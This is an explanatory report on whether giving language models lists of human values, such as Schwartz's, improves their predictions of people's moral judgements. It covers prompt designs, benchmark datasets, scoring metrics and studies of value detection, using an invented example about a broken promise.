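# Value-augmented prompting: does giving a language model a list of human values improve its predictions of moral judgements?

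## Three ways to ask a model for a moral judgement

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. To test how well a model predicts people's moral judgements, researchers describe a situation in the prompt, ask for a verdict and compare it with one that people gave. How they phrase the request affects the answer. A value-augmented prompt supplies a named set of human values and asks the model to reason through them before it judges. The set usually comes from psychology; a common choice is Shalom Schwartz's 1992 list of ten basic values. The idea is that people weigh values against each other when they judge, so a model that does the same should reach their verdicts more often.

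A small invented case makes the differences between prompts easier to see.

> Joan has promised to help her neighbour Pete move house on Saturday. On Friday night her younger brother rings, miserable about failing an exam, and asks her to spend the next day with him. Joan texts Pete that she is ill and goes to see her brother.

A zero-shot prompt puts one question after the story:

> Was it acceptable for Joan to tell Pete that she was ill? Answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

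Strictly, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no solved examples. Here it also means that the prompt requests no reasoning.

A chain-of-thought prompt keeps the story and the question and adds an instruction:

> Was it acceptable for Joan to tell Pete that she was ill? Think the situation through step by step and write out your reasoning. Then answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable" on the last line.

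A value-augmented prompt adds a list and some questions about it:

> Here are ten basic human values: self-direction (choosing your own thoughts and actions), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success through competence), power (status and control over others), security (safety and stability), conformity (following rules and expectations), tradition (respect for custom and religion), benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Which of these values are at stake in what Joan did? Which matters most, and why? Given your answers, was it acceptable for Joan to tell Pete she was ill? Answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable" on the last line.

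The chain-of-thought prompt adds no information about morality to the zero-shot prompt, but it has the model write out its reasoning before the verdict. A language model produces each word based on all the text so far, so a paragraph about Joan's lie, or about whether Pete can find someone else to help, affects the verdict that follows. The model chooses what that paragraph is about, whereas in the value-augmented prompt the researcher chooses the topic and asks the model to identify the values involved, decide which comes first, and then judge. In Joan's case, a sensible answer might name benevolence, which favours her brother and to some extent Pete, and conformity, which favours keeping the promise.

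A value-augmented prompt adds both written reasoning and a list of values to a zero-shot prompt, so if it scores better, the reasoning alone may explain the improvement. Comparing it with a chain-of-thought prompt tests the effect of the list, and can give a very different result from the zero-shot comparison. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) report an average gain over a label-only prompt of 3.6 percentage points for free reasoning and 3.7 for reasoning through values and an ethical theory.

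"Value-augmented" is a descriptive label, and a search for it will find little. The papers mostly use "value-grounded". Chakraborty and colleagues use the word in their subtitle, and *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompting strategies, cites their method as "value-grounded reasoning".

### A published template

Chakraborty and colleagues print the full prompts they used for a dataset called Value Kaleidoscope. Each prompt has slots for a scenario and a single value, such as honesty, both of which the dataset supplies. So even the plainest prompt mentions a value. That prompt asks for one label, "Support" or "Oppose", according to whether the value supports or opposes the scenario.

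The question is slightly different in their chain-of-thought version. The model must explain how it would handle the scenario for the given value, then decide whether to support or oppose the scenario itself. In Joan's case, telling Pete that she is ill plainly goes against honesty, and even people who think she did the right thing would agree. It is harder to decide whether to support what she did. Some of the difference in scores between the two prompts may therefore come from the change in wording rather than from the reasoning.

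The value-augmented template is much longer. It begins with an explanation that a scenario has an Actor, the main person or group, and Side Actors. The model must then assume that it is the Actor and that it believes in "Framework 1", which is one of four value systems, listed with a one-line definition of each value. For Joan's story, the model would assume that it is Joan and that it believes in Schwartz's ten values. It must analyse the scenario through that framework, discuss conflicts and dilemmas, consider how different perspectives within the framework could lead to different judgements, and give a label.

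The model then analyses the case again, still as the Actor, but the prompt now gives it "Framework 2", one of eight ethical theories, with a sentence of explanation. In Chakraborty and colleagues' main experiments, this is care ethics, which centres on empathy and responsibility within relationships. The model checks whether the new result agrees with its earlier label and whether its stance has shifted. It then summarises both rounds as its final reasoning and puts a final label on the last line. As Joan, it might first decide that the broken promise counts against the lie, then change its judgement under care ethics because of her brother's distress.

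This template differs from the simple prompt for Joan above in several ways. It gives the model all ten values and asks it to discuss them, without asking it to pick out the ones the situation expresses or to rank them. In one printed answer, about pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, the small model LLaMA 3.2 goes down the list and comments even on "achievement". The template also has the model judge as the person who acted, whereas most of the human labels come from onlookers. It always pairs a value system with an ethical theory, because Chakraborty and colleagues consider values alone too abstract to guide a model and theories alone too rigid. They may be right, but their experiments never test a list of values by itself. The template also has the model review its own answer, which the chain-of-thought prompt does not.

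The label-only prompt also leaves room for reasoning, because it tells the model to put the label on the last line. The answers that Chakraborty and colleagues print under the label-only heading for another dataset, UniMoral, contain several sentences of argument. If such answers were common, the measured gap between answering directly and reasoning first is smaller than the true gap.

### Where the gold labels come from

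Researchers score a model against a human answer, called the gold label. Chakraborty and colleagues use four datasets, and other papers often add a fifth, Scruples. The five datasets differ a good deal in who gave the answer.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses 31,000 short situations that people had typed into the public demonstration of an earlier moral-judgement system. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and marked whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. In the paper's example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, and the friend's well-being supports it. Human annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three of them accepted 87% of the markings. The model under test receives a situation and one of these values. Chakraborty and colleagues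 keep only the pairs marked "support" or "oppose", and test on 18,387 of them. The gold label is therefore GPT-4's judgement of whether a single value supports or opposes the action, not a verdict on the action itself.

UniMoral comes closer to an actual choice. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, used a language model to write new dilemmas based on 16 from classic psychological tests and to rephrase others from Reddit. Each dilemma has two possible actions. Joan's would be to keep her promise or to go to her brother. The model being tested receives the dilemma and both actions, and the gold label is the action one particular annotator chose. Three annotators answered each dilemma, so Chakraborty and colleagues' 582 English test items cover 194 dilemmas. The annotators also filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values and wrote short descriptions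 of themselves. In the UniMoral cases that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the model's answers draw on those self-descriptions under every type of prompt, so even the baseline there had some information about the person whose choice it was predicting.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that deliberately avoids dilemmas. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of its more than 130,000 examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios on which people disagreed. Chakraborty and colleagues use the part on deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. In half of that task, one person asks for something, such as for the dog to be walked, another offers an excuse, such as that the neighbours don't walk theirs, and the model must say whether the excuse is reasonable.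 The other half is about what roles require, for instance whether a high-school teacher ought to cook dinner for the students. Another part of ETHICS, on commonsense morality, has first-person stories in which the narrator either did something clearly wrong or did not. The researchers would probably have discarded Joan's lie after relabelling, because people would disagree about it.

Chakraborty and colleagues almost certainly cite the wrong paper for the fourth dataset, which they call MoralCoT and describe as 148 vignettes about such things as cutting in line, property damage and cannonballing. They credit it to *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) by Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues. That paper presents REVEAL, a benchmark for checking reasoning step by step. Its questions concern general knowledge, sport and numerical estimates, and it has no moral vignettes. The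 description instead matches the 148 cases in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) by Jin, Levine and colleagues, of which 66 are about jumping a queue, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about cannonballing into a pool at a summer camp. Jin and colleagues call this dataset MoralExceptQA and use the name MoralCoT for a prompting method. In that method, researchers ask a model what a rule is for, whether the breach defeats that purpose and what else is at stake, and feed each answer into the next question. The method is similar to value-augmented prompting, but it uses a theory about rules instead of a list of values.

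Each vignette describes a possible exception to a rule, and the model classifies breaking the rule as permissible or not. The gold label comes from surveys of US residents. Of 86 people, 88% said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting in line, so the label is "permissible". Only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the set also contains step-by-step human justifications, but Jin and colleagues describe only verdicts.

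*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,000 real anecdotes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe something they did and ask whether they were wrong. Joan could have posted her story there unchanged. The model receives the title and the story, and picks one of five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The gold label is the verdict that got the most votes from commenters. In one anecdote, the author shut the door on a salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested", and all seven commenters who voted said the salesperson was wrong. *ProMoral-Bench* lists Scruples and ETHICS among the datasets commonly used to test moral prompts.

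### What the scores count

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the gold label. It can overstate a model's ability when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose people call eight of ten stories like Joan's acceptable and two not acceptable. A model that answers "acceptable" every time is 80% accurate, even though it does not distinguish between any of the stories. A model that correctly labels six of the eight acceptable stories and both unacceptable ones is also 80% accurate.

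F1 scores a model on each possible answer by combining precision and recall. Precision is how often the model was right when it gave that answer, and recall is the share of cases with that gold label that the model labelled correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the possible answers.

| | Model that always answers "acceptable" | Model that discriminates |
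|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "acceptable" | 0.89 (precision 0.8, recall 1) | 0.86 (precision 1, recall 0.75) |
| F1 for "not acceptable" | 0 | 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1) |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Some papers report weighted F1, which gives more weight to the more common answer. The first model would score 0.71 on this measure, so weighted F1 is more lenient towards a model that favours one answer. Chakraborty and colleagues use weighted F1 for UniMoral and macro-F1 for the other three datasets. They also report accuracy for all four datasets.

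The queue and swimming-pool vignettes show the same effect with real figures. Respondents allowed the exception in 39% of them, so a program that always answers "no" is 60.8% accurate, with a weighted F1 of 46.0. When Jin and colleagues used their MoralCoT prompt with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that time, accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, but weighted F1 rose from 53.9 to 64.5. Most of the prompt's effect does not show up in accuracy. The model stuck to the rule almost every time when asked directly, but with the longer prompt it began to allow exceptions, some of them the wrong ones.

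These numbers measure agreement with the people who supplied the labels, not whether a verdict is morally correct. Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right or wrong, and set aside prescriptive ethics, the study of what they ought to judge. If most commenters excused Joan's lie, a model that condemned it would be marked wrong, even if a moral philosopher agreed with the model.

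Disagreement among people also limits how high a score can go. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew exactly what share of the community would choose each verdict could reach a macro-F1 of at most 0.71 on their anecdotes. Their measure of human performance was 0.49. UniMoral has a stricter limit for any prompt that leaves out who is judging. If two annotators would go to the brother and one would help Pete move, a single answer for all three is correct for at most two of them.

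## The list of values in the prompt

Researchers who write value-augmented prompts usually use an existing list of values. Chakraborty and colleagues tried four: Schwartz's ten values, the moral foundations, Milton Rokeach's thirty-six values and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The people who drew up these lists were not trying to predict moral judgements of individual cases, and the lists do not all describe the same kind of thing.

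### What each list describes

Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise. In his theory, a basic value is a goal that a person or group holds across situations, and people differ in how much each goal matters to them. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) traces the ten values to three things that people everywhere have to cope with: their bodily needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of their groups. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of the values people express on social media, reports that the original evidence came from a 56-item questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries.

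The ten values form a circle. Neighbours, such as power and achievement, have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Schwartz (2022) says that people almost everywhere experience conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism. The values fall into four larger groups, which form two opposing pairs. Openness to change, which includes self-direction, opposes conservation, which includes conformity and security. Self-enhancement, which includes power, opposes self-transcendence, which consists of benevolence and universalism.

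These are conflicts between goals in general, but other values can conflict in a particular case. Benevolence and conformity are next to each other on the circle, yet in Joan's case benevolence favours her brother and conformity favours keeping her promise to Pete.

Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of the circle into ten values was arbitrary, and he later compared the values to the colours on a colour wheel, which shade into each other. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values, partly because the broad values could hide differences, and tested them with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in 10 countries. For example, the 1992 list has a single value, security, that covers both the security of society and personal security. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration,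 but caring about personal security did not predict that view.

The finer list changes the analysis of Joan's case. Benevolence splits into caring, which favours her brother, and dependability, which favours Pete if he counts as part of her circle. Conformity splits into following rules, which favours keeping the promise, and not upsetting people, which could favour the lie, since "I'm ill" is easier for Pete to hear than "I'd rather see my brother".

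Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, is about moral intuitions, the quick sense that something is wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues' prompt lists six foundations, each naming a good and its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, liberty and oppression. All six bear on right and wrong, whereas Schwartz's list also contains stimulation and hedonism, which can explain an action, such as skipping a house move, but rarely excuse it. The foundations are coarser than Schwartz's values, however. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, used Schwartz's 19 values for political texts partly because the foundations don't distinguish personal from societal security.

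Rokeach's 1973 list has 18 "terminal" values, or ends in life, such as freedom and true friendship, and 18 "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as being helpful or responsible. Like Schwartz's list, it describes people. *Psychology and Value*, a textbook chapter, presents both among the influential theories of people's values. Rokeach's is the only one of the four lists that names honesty, which matters a good deal for Joan's text message.

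Hofstede's dimensions compare whole societies. They include individualism against collectivism, power distance (how far a society accepts unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance.

| List | Entries | What it describes | Entries closest to Joan's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1992 | 10 | Goals that guide people's lives | Benevolence, conformity |
| Schwartz, refined | 19 | The same goals, more finely divided | Benevolence (caring and dependability), conformity (rules and interpersonal) |
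| Moral foundations | 6 | Kinds of moral intuition | Care, fairness, loyalty |
| Rokeach | 36 | Ends in life and ways of behaving | Honest, responsible, loving, true friendship |
| Hofstede | 6 | Differences between societies | Individualism against collectivism |

There is a case for using personal values to predict judgements. *Basic Human Values* places Schwartz's theory in a tradition that treats values as the standards people use to judge actions and each other. That case is harder to make for Hofstede's dimensions. Chakraborty and colleagues' template presents the list as something to believe in, but most of Hofstede's entries are scales with two ends, such as "individualism vs. collectivism". A person cannot believe in a scale, and the prompt does not specify a position on it.

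Even a society's position on the scale would be weak evidence about one of its members, so knowing where Joan lives would probably reveal little about whether she puts family before promises. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports, from work in 82 countries, that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the average order is similar in most societal groups. *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) describes a separate set of three dimensions that Schwartz uses for cultures.

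### The search for the best pair

To choose a list, Chakraborty and colleagues paired each of the four value systems with each of eight ethical theories, making 32 pairs. They tested every pair on two fairly small models, LLaMA-3.1 Instruct (8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Mistral-Nemo (12.2 billion). A pair's score is the mean of eight accuracies, one for each model on each of the four datasets.

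Schwartz's values with care ethics came first, at 62.73% (standard deviation 6.18 points), followed by the moral foundations with deontology, at 62.33% (standard deviation 7.39 points). The 0.40-point gap is about a fifteenth of the smaller standard deviation.

Much of that spread probably comes from the datasets rather than the prompts. If one dataset is much easier than another, a model's scores will vary widely even when the prompt works equally well on both. A better test would compare the two pairs on each model and dataset separately to see whether the same pair scores higher each time. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report this comparison.

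The 0.40-point lead is still fragile. Each dataset has equal weight in the average, so the 148 vignettes about rule-breaking count as much as Value Kaleidoscope, which is over a hundred times larger. If one of the two models had got five more vignettes wrong, Schwartz with care ethics would have finished second. The models' answers were also partly random (the temperature was 0.7), so a second run could easily have produced a change of that size.

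The paper also has a larger internal discrepancy. Its detailed results for Schwartz with care ethics, on the same two models and four datasets, average 65.8%, not 62.73%. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is almost eight times the gap between first and second place. Plain reasoning averages about 65.5% on these two models in the detailed results, so Schwartz's values are either slightly ahead of it or nearly three points behind, depending on which figure is right.

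Chakraborty and colleagues then used the winning pair for the other ten models and tested it on the same four datasets they had used to choose it. The best of 32 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, and some of that luck can carry over when the same cases are tested again. The plain reasoning prompt had only one wording, so it did not have this advantage. The effect may be small, because ten of the twelve models were not used in the search. The researchers could have avoided it by choosing the pair with the separate training examples that three of the datasets include.

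Every prompt in the grid pairs a list with a theory, so we cannot tell from the scores how much either contributes. The content of the list may matter less than one would expect. Chakraborty and colleagues count pairs with Hofstede's dimensions among the more reliable ones, especially when the theory is care ethics or utilitarianism. If a list made for comparing nations works about as reliably as one made for individuals, the models may benefit more from the ethical theory or from the longer analysis.

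### What definitions and added knowledge do

The prompt also has to explain the values, and a short explanation can change their meaning. Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the people with whom one is in frequent personal contact. In Chakraborty and colleagues' prompt, benevolence "promotes kindness and goodwill toward others", with no mention of closeness. Only the first definition gives a model a reason to put Joan's brother ahead of Pete. The prompt for Rokeach's values lists their names in two rows without defining them individually, so the grid compared different amounts of explanation as well as different theories.

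The best evidence on value definitions comes from a related task, value detection, in which a model names the values a text expresses and researchers compare its answers with human annotators' labels. The model doesn't make moral judgements in this task, so one that scores well could still judge actions differently from most people.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EAVIT*, studied the drawbacks of long definitions. They used the 19 refined values plus a twentieth, objectivity, and gave each a paragraph with examples of arguments that appeal to it. The full set takes about 2,500 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The length helps clarify what each value covers. For example, the paragraph for "benevolence: caring" includes being honest, which few readers would guess from the name. Under that definition, Joan's lie counts against the same value that favours visiting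 her brother.

When Zhu and colleagues put all the definitions into one prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached an F1 of 0.53 on a test set of short arguments, and the larger GPT-4o reached 0.52. They noticed that the models tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the list, so the order may affect the result.

Their own method, EAVIT, shortens the list for each text. They trained a smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to detect values, and ran it five times on each text. The method accepts values detected in more than 80% of the runs and drops those detected in less than 20%. GPT-4o-mini then receives the definitions of the remaining values, 3.3 on average, and determines which apply to the text. F1 rose to 0.66 with about 450 tokens per text. The cost of labelling 3,400 texts fell from $1.22 to $0.27, not counting $3.90 for generating extra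 training data.

Some of the improvement comes from the detector, which scored 0.57 on its own. In an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of length, Zhu and colleagues kept the detector but removed the lower cut-off, so GPT-4o-mini had to consider nearly every value again. The prompt grew from 510 to 2,450 tokens and F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer list also gave the model more wrong values to choose from. The drop in F1 may also be smaller with current models, for which 2,500 tokens is a very short prompt.

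Yeste and Rosso kept each definition to one line and tested whether extra explanation helps when it is relevant to the text. They used news articles and political manifestos in which annotators had labelled each sentence with any of the 19 values it expressed. About half the sentences expressed none. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short entries: 19 definitions, 25 guidelines for annotators and 14 notes on the theory, such as how to tell neighbouring values apart. For each sentence, a program picked the two entries closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt. They also varied how much of the surrounding text the model could read. The scores are macro-F1.

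| Model | Sentence alone | Sentence and two entries | Whole article | Whole article and two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Adding the two entries raised every model's score by about 0.02 to 0.03, while adding the rest of the article lowered it. Model size made little difference. Yeste and Rosso also fine-tuned a much smaller model, DeBERTa, on labelled sentences. It scored 0.314, higher than all three, and unlike them it did better when given the whole article.

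To check whether the added entries helped merely by putting more text about values into the prompt, Yeste and Rosso gave Gemma two random entries instead. These made almost no difference when the prompt included surrounding text, and added only 0.008 when it had the sentence alone. Entries chosen to fit the sentence beat random ones by 0.013 to 0.024, so most of Gemma's gain came from the relevance of the explanations. DeBERTa, which had been trained with the entries, gained almost as much from random entries as from chosen ones.

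A list such as Schwartz's ten values is the same for every case, so it is more like the random entries than the chosen ones. The comparison is rough, because Gemma's prompt already defined all 19 values in one line each, and a model without any list might gain more from a general one. Still, it suggests that a note on the difference between caring and dependability would help more with Joan's case than longer definitions of all ten values.

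Added knowledge can also cause errors. In one article, a minister argued that keeping up living standards requires immigration. DeBERTa first labelled the sentence as caring, then correctly as societal security when given the whole article and two entries on that value. In another sentence from the same article, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. DeBERTa had correctly labelled this sentence as conformity to rules, but with the entries it added societal security, which the annotators had not found. Of the sentences whose labels changed after retrieval, 23% became fully correct and 20% stopped being correct.

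### Sorting values into groups first

Instead of considering all nineteen values at once, a system could first decide which of Schwartz's larger groups are present, then look only at the values inside them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested this on 74,231 sentences from the same collection. They used eight overlapping groups, the four described above and four others: growth, self-protection, personal focus and social focus. Most of their systems were versions of DeBERTa that they had trained for the task.

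The groups were not easy to detect either. The best macro-F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection, but only 0.42 for openness to change and conservation. Openness to change had an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.50 for conservation, probably because only about 8% of sentences express openness.

Yeste and Rosso then used the groups as a gate, so that the system could predict a value only if it had first detected that value's group. Predicting the values directly was significantly better in four of the eight groups, but not in the other four. In the growth group, for instance, the best macro-F1 was 0.286 without the gate and 0.271 with it.

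A gate can remove false detections, but it can never recover a value that the system would have missed anyway. The share of true cases it finds is

recall with gate = recall without gate × share of those cases in which the group is also detected.

Suppose a system finds conformity in 60% of the texts that express it, and detects the conservation group in 80% of those. With the gate, it finds conformity in only 48%. Prompting a model to choose among the groups first would carry the same risk. If the model chose self-transcendence for Joan's case and left out conservation, it would never check for conformity, and its analysis might omit the promise to Pete.

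Yeste and Rosso ran each system only once and advise caution about differences below one or two points. They also tried a lighter gate, based on similarity of meaning, on a prompted language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The gate raised scores in five groups and lowered them in three, by at most 0.02. They did not test letting the groups guide the model while keeping every value available.

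## Finding the values in a text, and finding ones that are not there

A model has to work out which values a text expresses before it can weigh them against each other. This step, value identification, is a multi-label task because a text can express one value, several or none. With Schwartz's list of ten values, the model makes ten yes-or-no decisions about Joan's story.

Suppose readers find two values in the story, benevolence and conformity. One model names both but adds security and hedonism, while another names only benevolence.

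| | Model that names four values | Model that names one value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (named values that readers also found) | 2 of 4 = 0.5 | 1 of 1 = 1 |
| Recall (readers' values that the model named) | 2 of 2 = 1 | 1 of 2 = 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The F1 scores are equal, but the two models' mistakes would affect a value-augmented prompt differently. The model that named four values would base its prediction partly on Joan's pleasure and safety, which have little to do with the case. The other model's prediction would not take the promise to Pete into account. In this report, spurious value attribution means naming a value that human readers do not find in the text.

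### One question or several

A researcher can ask about each value in a separate prompt or about the whole list in one. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments that people had labelled with five moral foundations. In the single-prompt version, the model writes a 1 or a 0 next to each foundation.

Asking about all the moral foundations at once worked better than asking about them one at a time. On about 18,000 Reddit comments, F1 rose by between 0.03 and 0.25, depending on the foundation. It rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because the appendix gives different one-at-a-time scores for the same comments, 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity. Using the appendix score halves the gain for sanctity. The lower sanctity score may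 come from an earlier GPT-4 study whose results appear in the same chart.

Chen and colleagues think the model benefits from the way values occur together. In a set of arguments labelled with Schwartz's values, for example, those that express hedonism also tend to express stimulation (a correlation of 0.32), so a label for one is evidence for the other. To test this, they again asked about one foundation at a time, but included the labels for the other four in the prompt. F1 was 0.09 to 0.29 higher than with separate questions that lacked those labels, and about as high as when asking about all the foundations at once. For care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58.

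The result supports their explanation, but it also fits another, that seeing the whole list helps a model by showing what each entry does not cover. A model asked only whether Joan's story expresses security might say yes, because the story mentions illness and family. With benevolence next to it on the list, security looks like a poorer match. The prompts with four labels filled in also named the other foundations, so they would have helped in the same way. Putting random labels into the prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

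The advantage of a complete list probably has limits, since five short names are much easier to compare than twenty paragraphs. In the EAVIT experiments described above, Zhu and colleagues got better results after cutting twenty long definitions down to the few that might apply.

Chen and colleagues also tried asking for a reason for every label, and that prompt did significantly worse than all their others. They suggest that spotting a value does not require analysis. Looking for reasons may also encourage far-fetched connections. One solved example in that prompt, a comment about whether a French party's voters are evil, is labelled with sanctity because evil "is linked to Degradation". With connections that loose, a model could find almost any value on the list in Joan's story.

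### How far people agree

Precision and recall depend on a gold label, which is only meaningful if readers broadly agree about what a text expresses. *Whose Values?* measured this agreement by having 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expressed each of the 19 refined Schwartz values. The raters first completed training exercises and passed a short test on what the values mean.

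The researchers compared raters with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the 19 values in the same order for a post and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training on the task | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
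| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed most. Its correlation with individuals was then 0.294, which is 46% higher than the agreement between two people. Each person's ratings contain quirks, and averaging cancels some of them out, so an average is usually closer to a given person's ratings than another individual's ratings are. A model trained on averages has the same advantage, so the higher correlation does not show that it understands posts better than people do. The fine-tuned model agreed with individuals about as well as the average of eight or more people did.

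Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict how strongly they saw it in a post. The adjustment in the last row of the table uses each person's answers to 25 extra questions, chosen because people had disagreed about them in an earlier round.

Caring and dependability, the two values that conflict in Joan's case, were among the three that raters disagreed about most. On average, a person's rating differed from the other raters' average by 1.62 points for caring and 1.51 for dependability, compared with 0.41 for personal security. The figure for personal security may be low only because people rarely saw that value and mostly agreed on zero.

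The correlations are low partly because of how the measure treats zeros. If two people each see a single value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about –0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the post out. It is also undefined when only one side's ratings are all zero, so finding three values in a post where a person found none does not lower a model's score. Posts where people saw no values were probably rare, because GPT-4o had screened the posts and the researchers favoured those it rated highly for some value. The study therefore tells us much more about which values people see in a post than about whether they see any.

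### Missed values and false ones

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) measured separately how often models miss values that are in a text and how often they find ones that are not. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments, which nearly 700 people had labelled with the five moral foundations.

Since the annotators often disagreed, Skorski and Landowska did not simply take the majority's answer as correct. They used a Bayesian method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. For each text, it calculates

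probability that a foundation is present ∝ how common the foundation is × the probability of each annotator's answer if it is present

and does the same for "absent", then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of texts express care, and a typical annotator marks it in half of those texts and in 10% of the others. If one such annotator marks care in Joan's story, the weights are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "present" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "absent", so the probability that the story expresses care is 0.10 / 0.18, or 56%. If a second typical annotator does not mark it, the weights become 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, and the probability falls to 41%. An answer from a more reliable annotator would change the probability more.

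On average, people missed 52.7% of the cases in which a foundation was present, and the models missed 19.4%. The average false-positive rate, which is the share of texts without a foundation that were marked as having it, was 10.1% for people and 16.1% for the models. These rates vary widely between foundations and kinds of text.

| | Care in tweets: missed | Care in tweets: false positives | Sanctity in news: missed | Sanctity in news: false positives |
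|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.2% | 35.8% | 36.1% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.2% | 28.5% | 47.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.9% | 28.2% | 32.2% | 3.8% |
| Average person | 50.3% | 6.9% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

The models marked care as present in more than a quarter of the tweets that did not express it, at least four times the human rate. In the news texts, they missed sanctity less often than people did, and also marked it less often where it was absent.

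A false-positive rate matters more when the value is rare. If 100 of 1,000 texts express a foundation, a model with the average error rates finds 81 of them and wrongly marks 145 of the other 900, so only 36% of its marks are correct. An average person finds 47 and wrongly marks 91, so 34% of their marks are correct. A model's mark is about as likely to be correct as a person's, but the model makes many more of them. A value-augmented prompt based on the model's marks would therefore include more relevant values and also more irrelevant ones.

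The study's main weakness is that nobody knows the true labels. The method infers them from the annotators, one of which is the language model, so the model has some influence on the standard used to judge it.

Skorski and Landowska also print three comments in which Claude found moral content and no human annotator did. One asks whether President Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator", and Claude marks care, fairness and authority. Another condemns a therapist for breaking a confidence. Claude marks all five foundations, and its reason for sanctity is that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Skorski and Landowska count these as human misses, and report that an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the cases reviewed. By the definition used here, Claude's labels are spurious attributions. The comment about the therapist calls the behaviour immoral, so the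 annotators do seem to have missed some moral content, but the case for sanctity is weak.

### Texts that express no value

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had people and models write one-sentence morals for stories. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages, and 588 people each wrote a moral for one of the summaries. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. The same two models then labelled every moral with Schwartz's ten values, using an all-at-once prompt based on the one from Chen and colleagues. (An appendix names a different OpenAI model, o4-mini, for the labelling.)

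| | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written morals with no value | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Model-written morals with no value | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Human-written morals that express security | 17.3% | 65.1% |
| Average number of values in a human-written moral | 0.8 | 2.4 |

(The 0.1% must contain an error or come from a different count, because 0.1% of 392 morals is less than one.)

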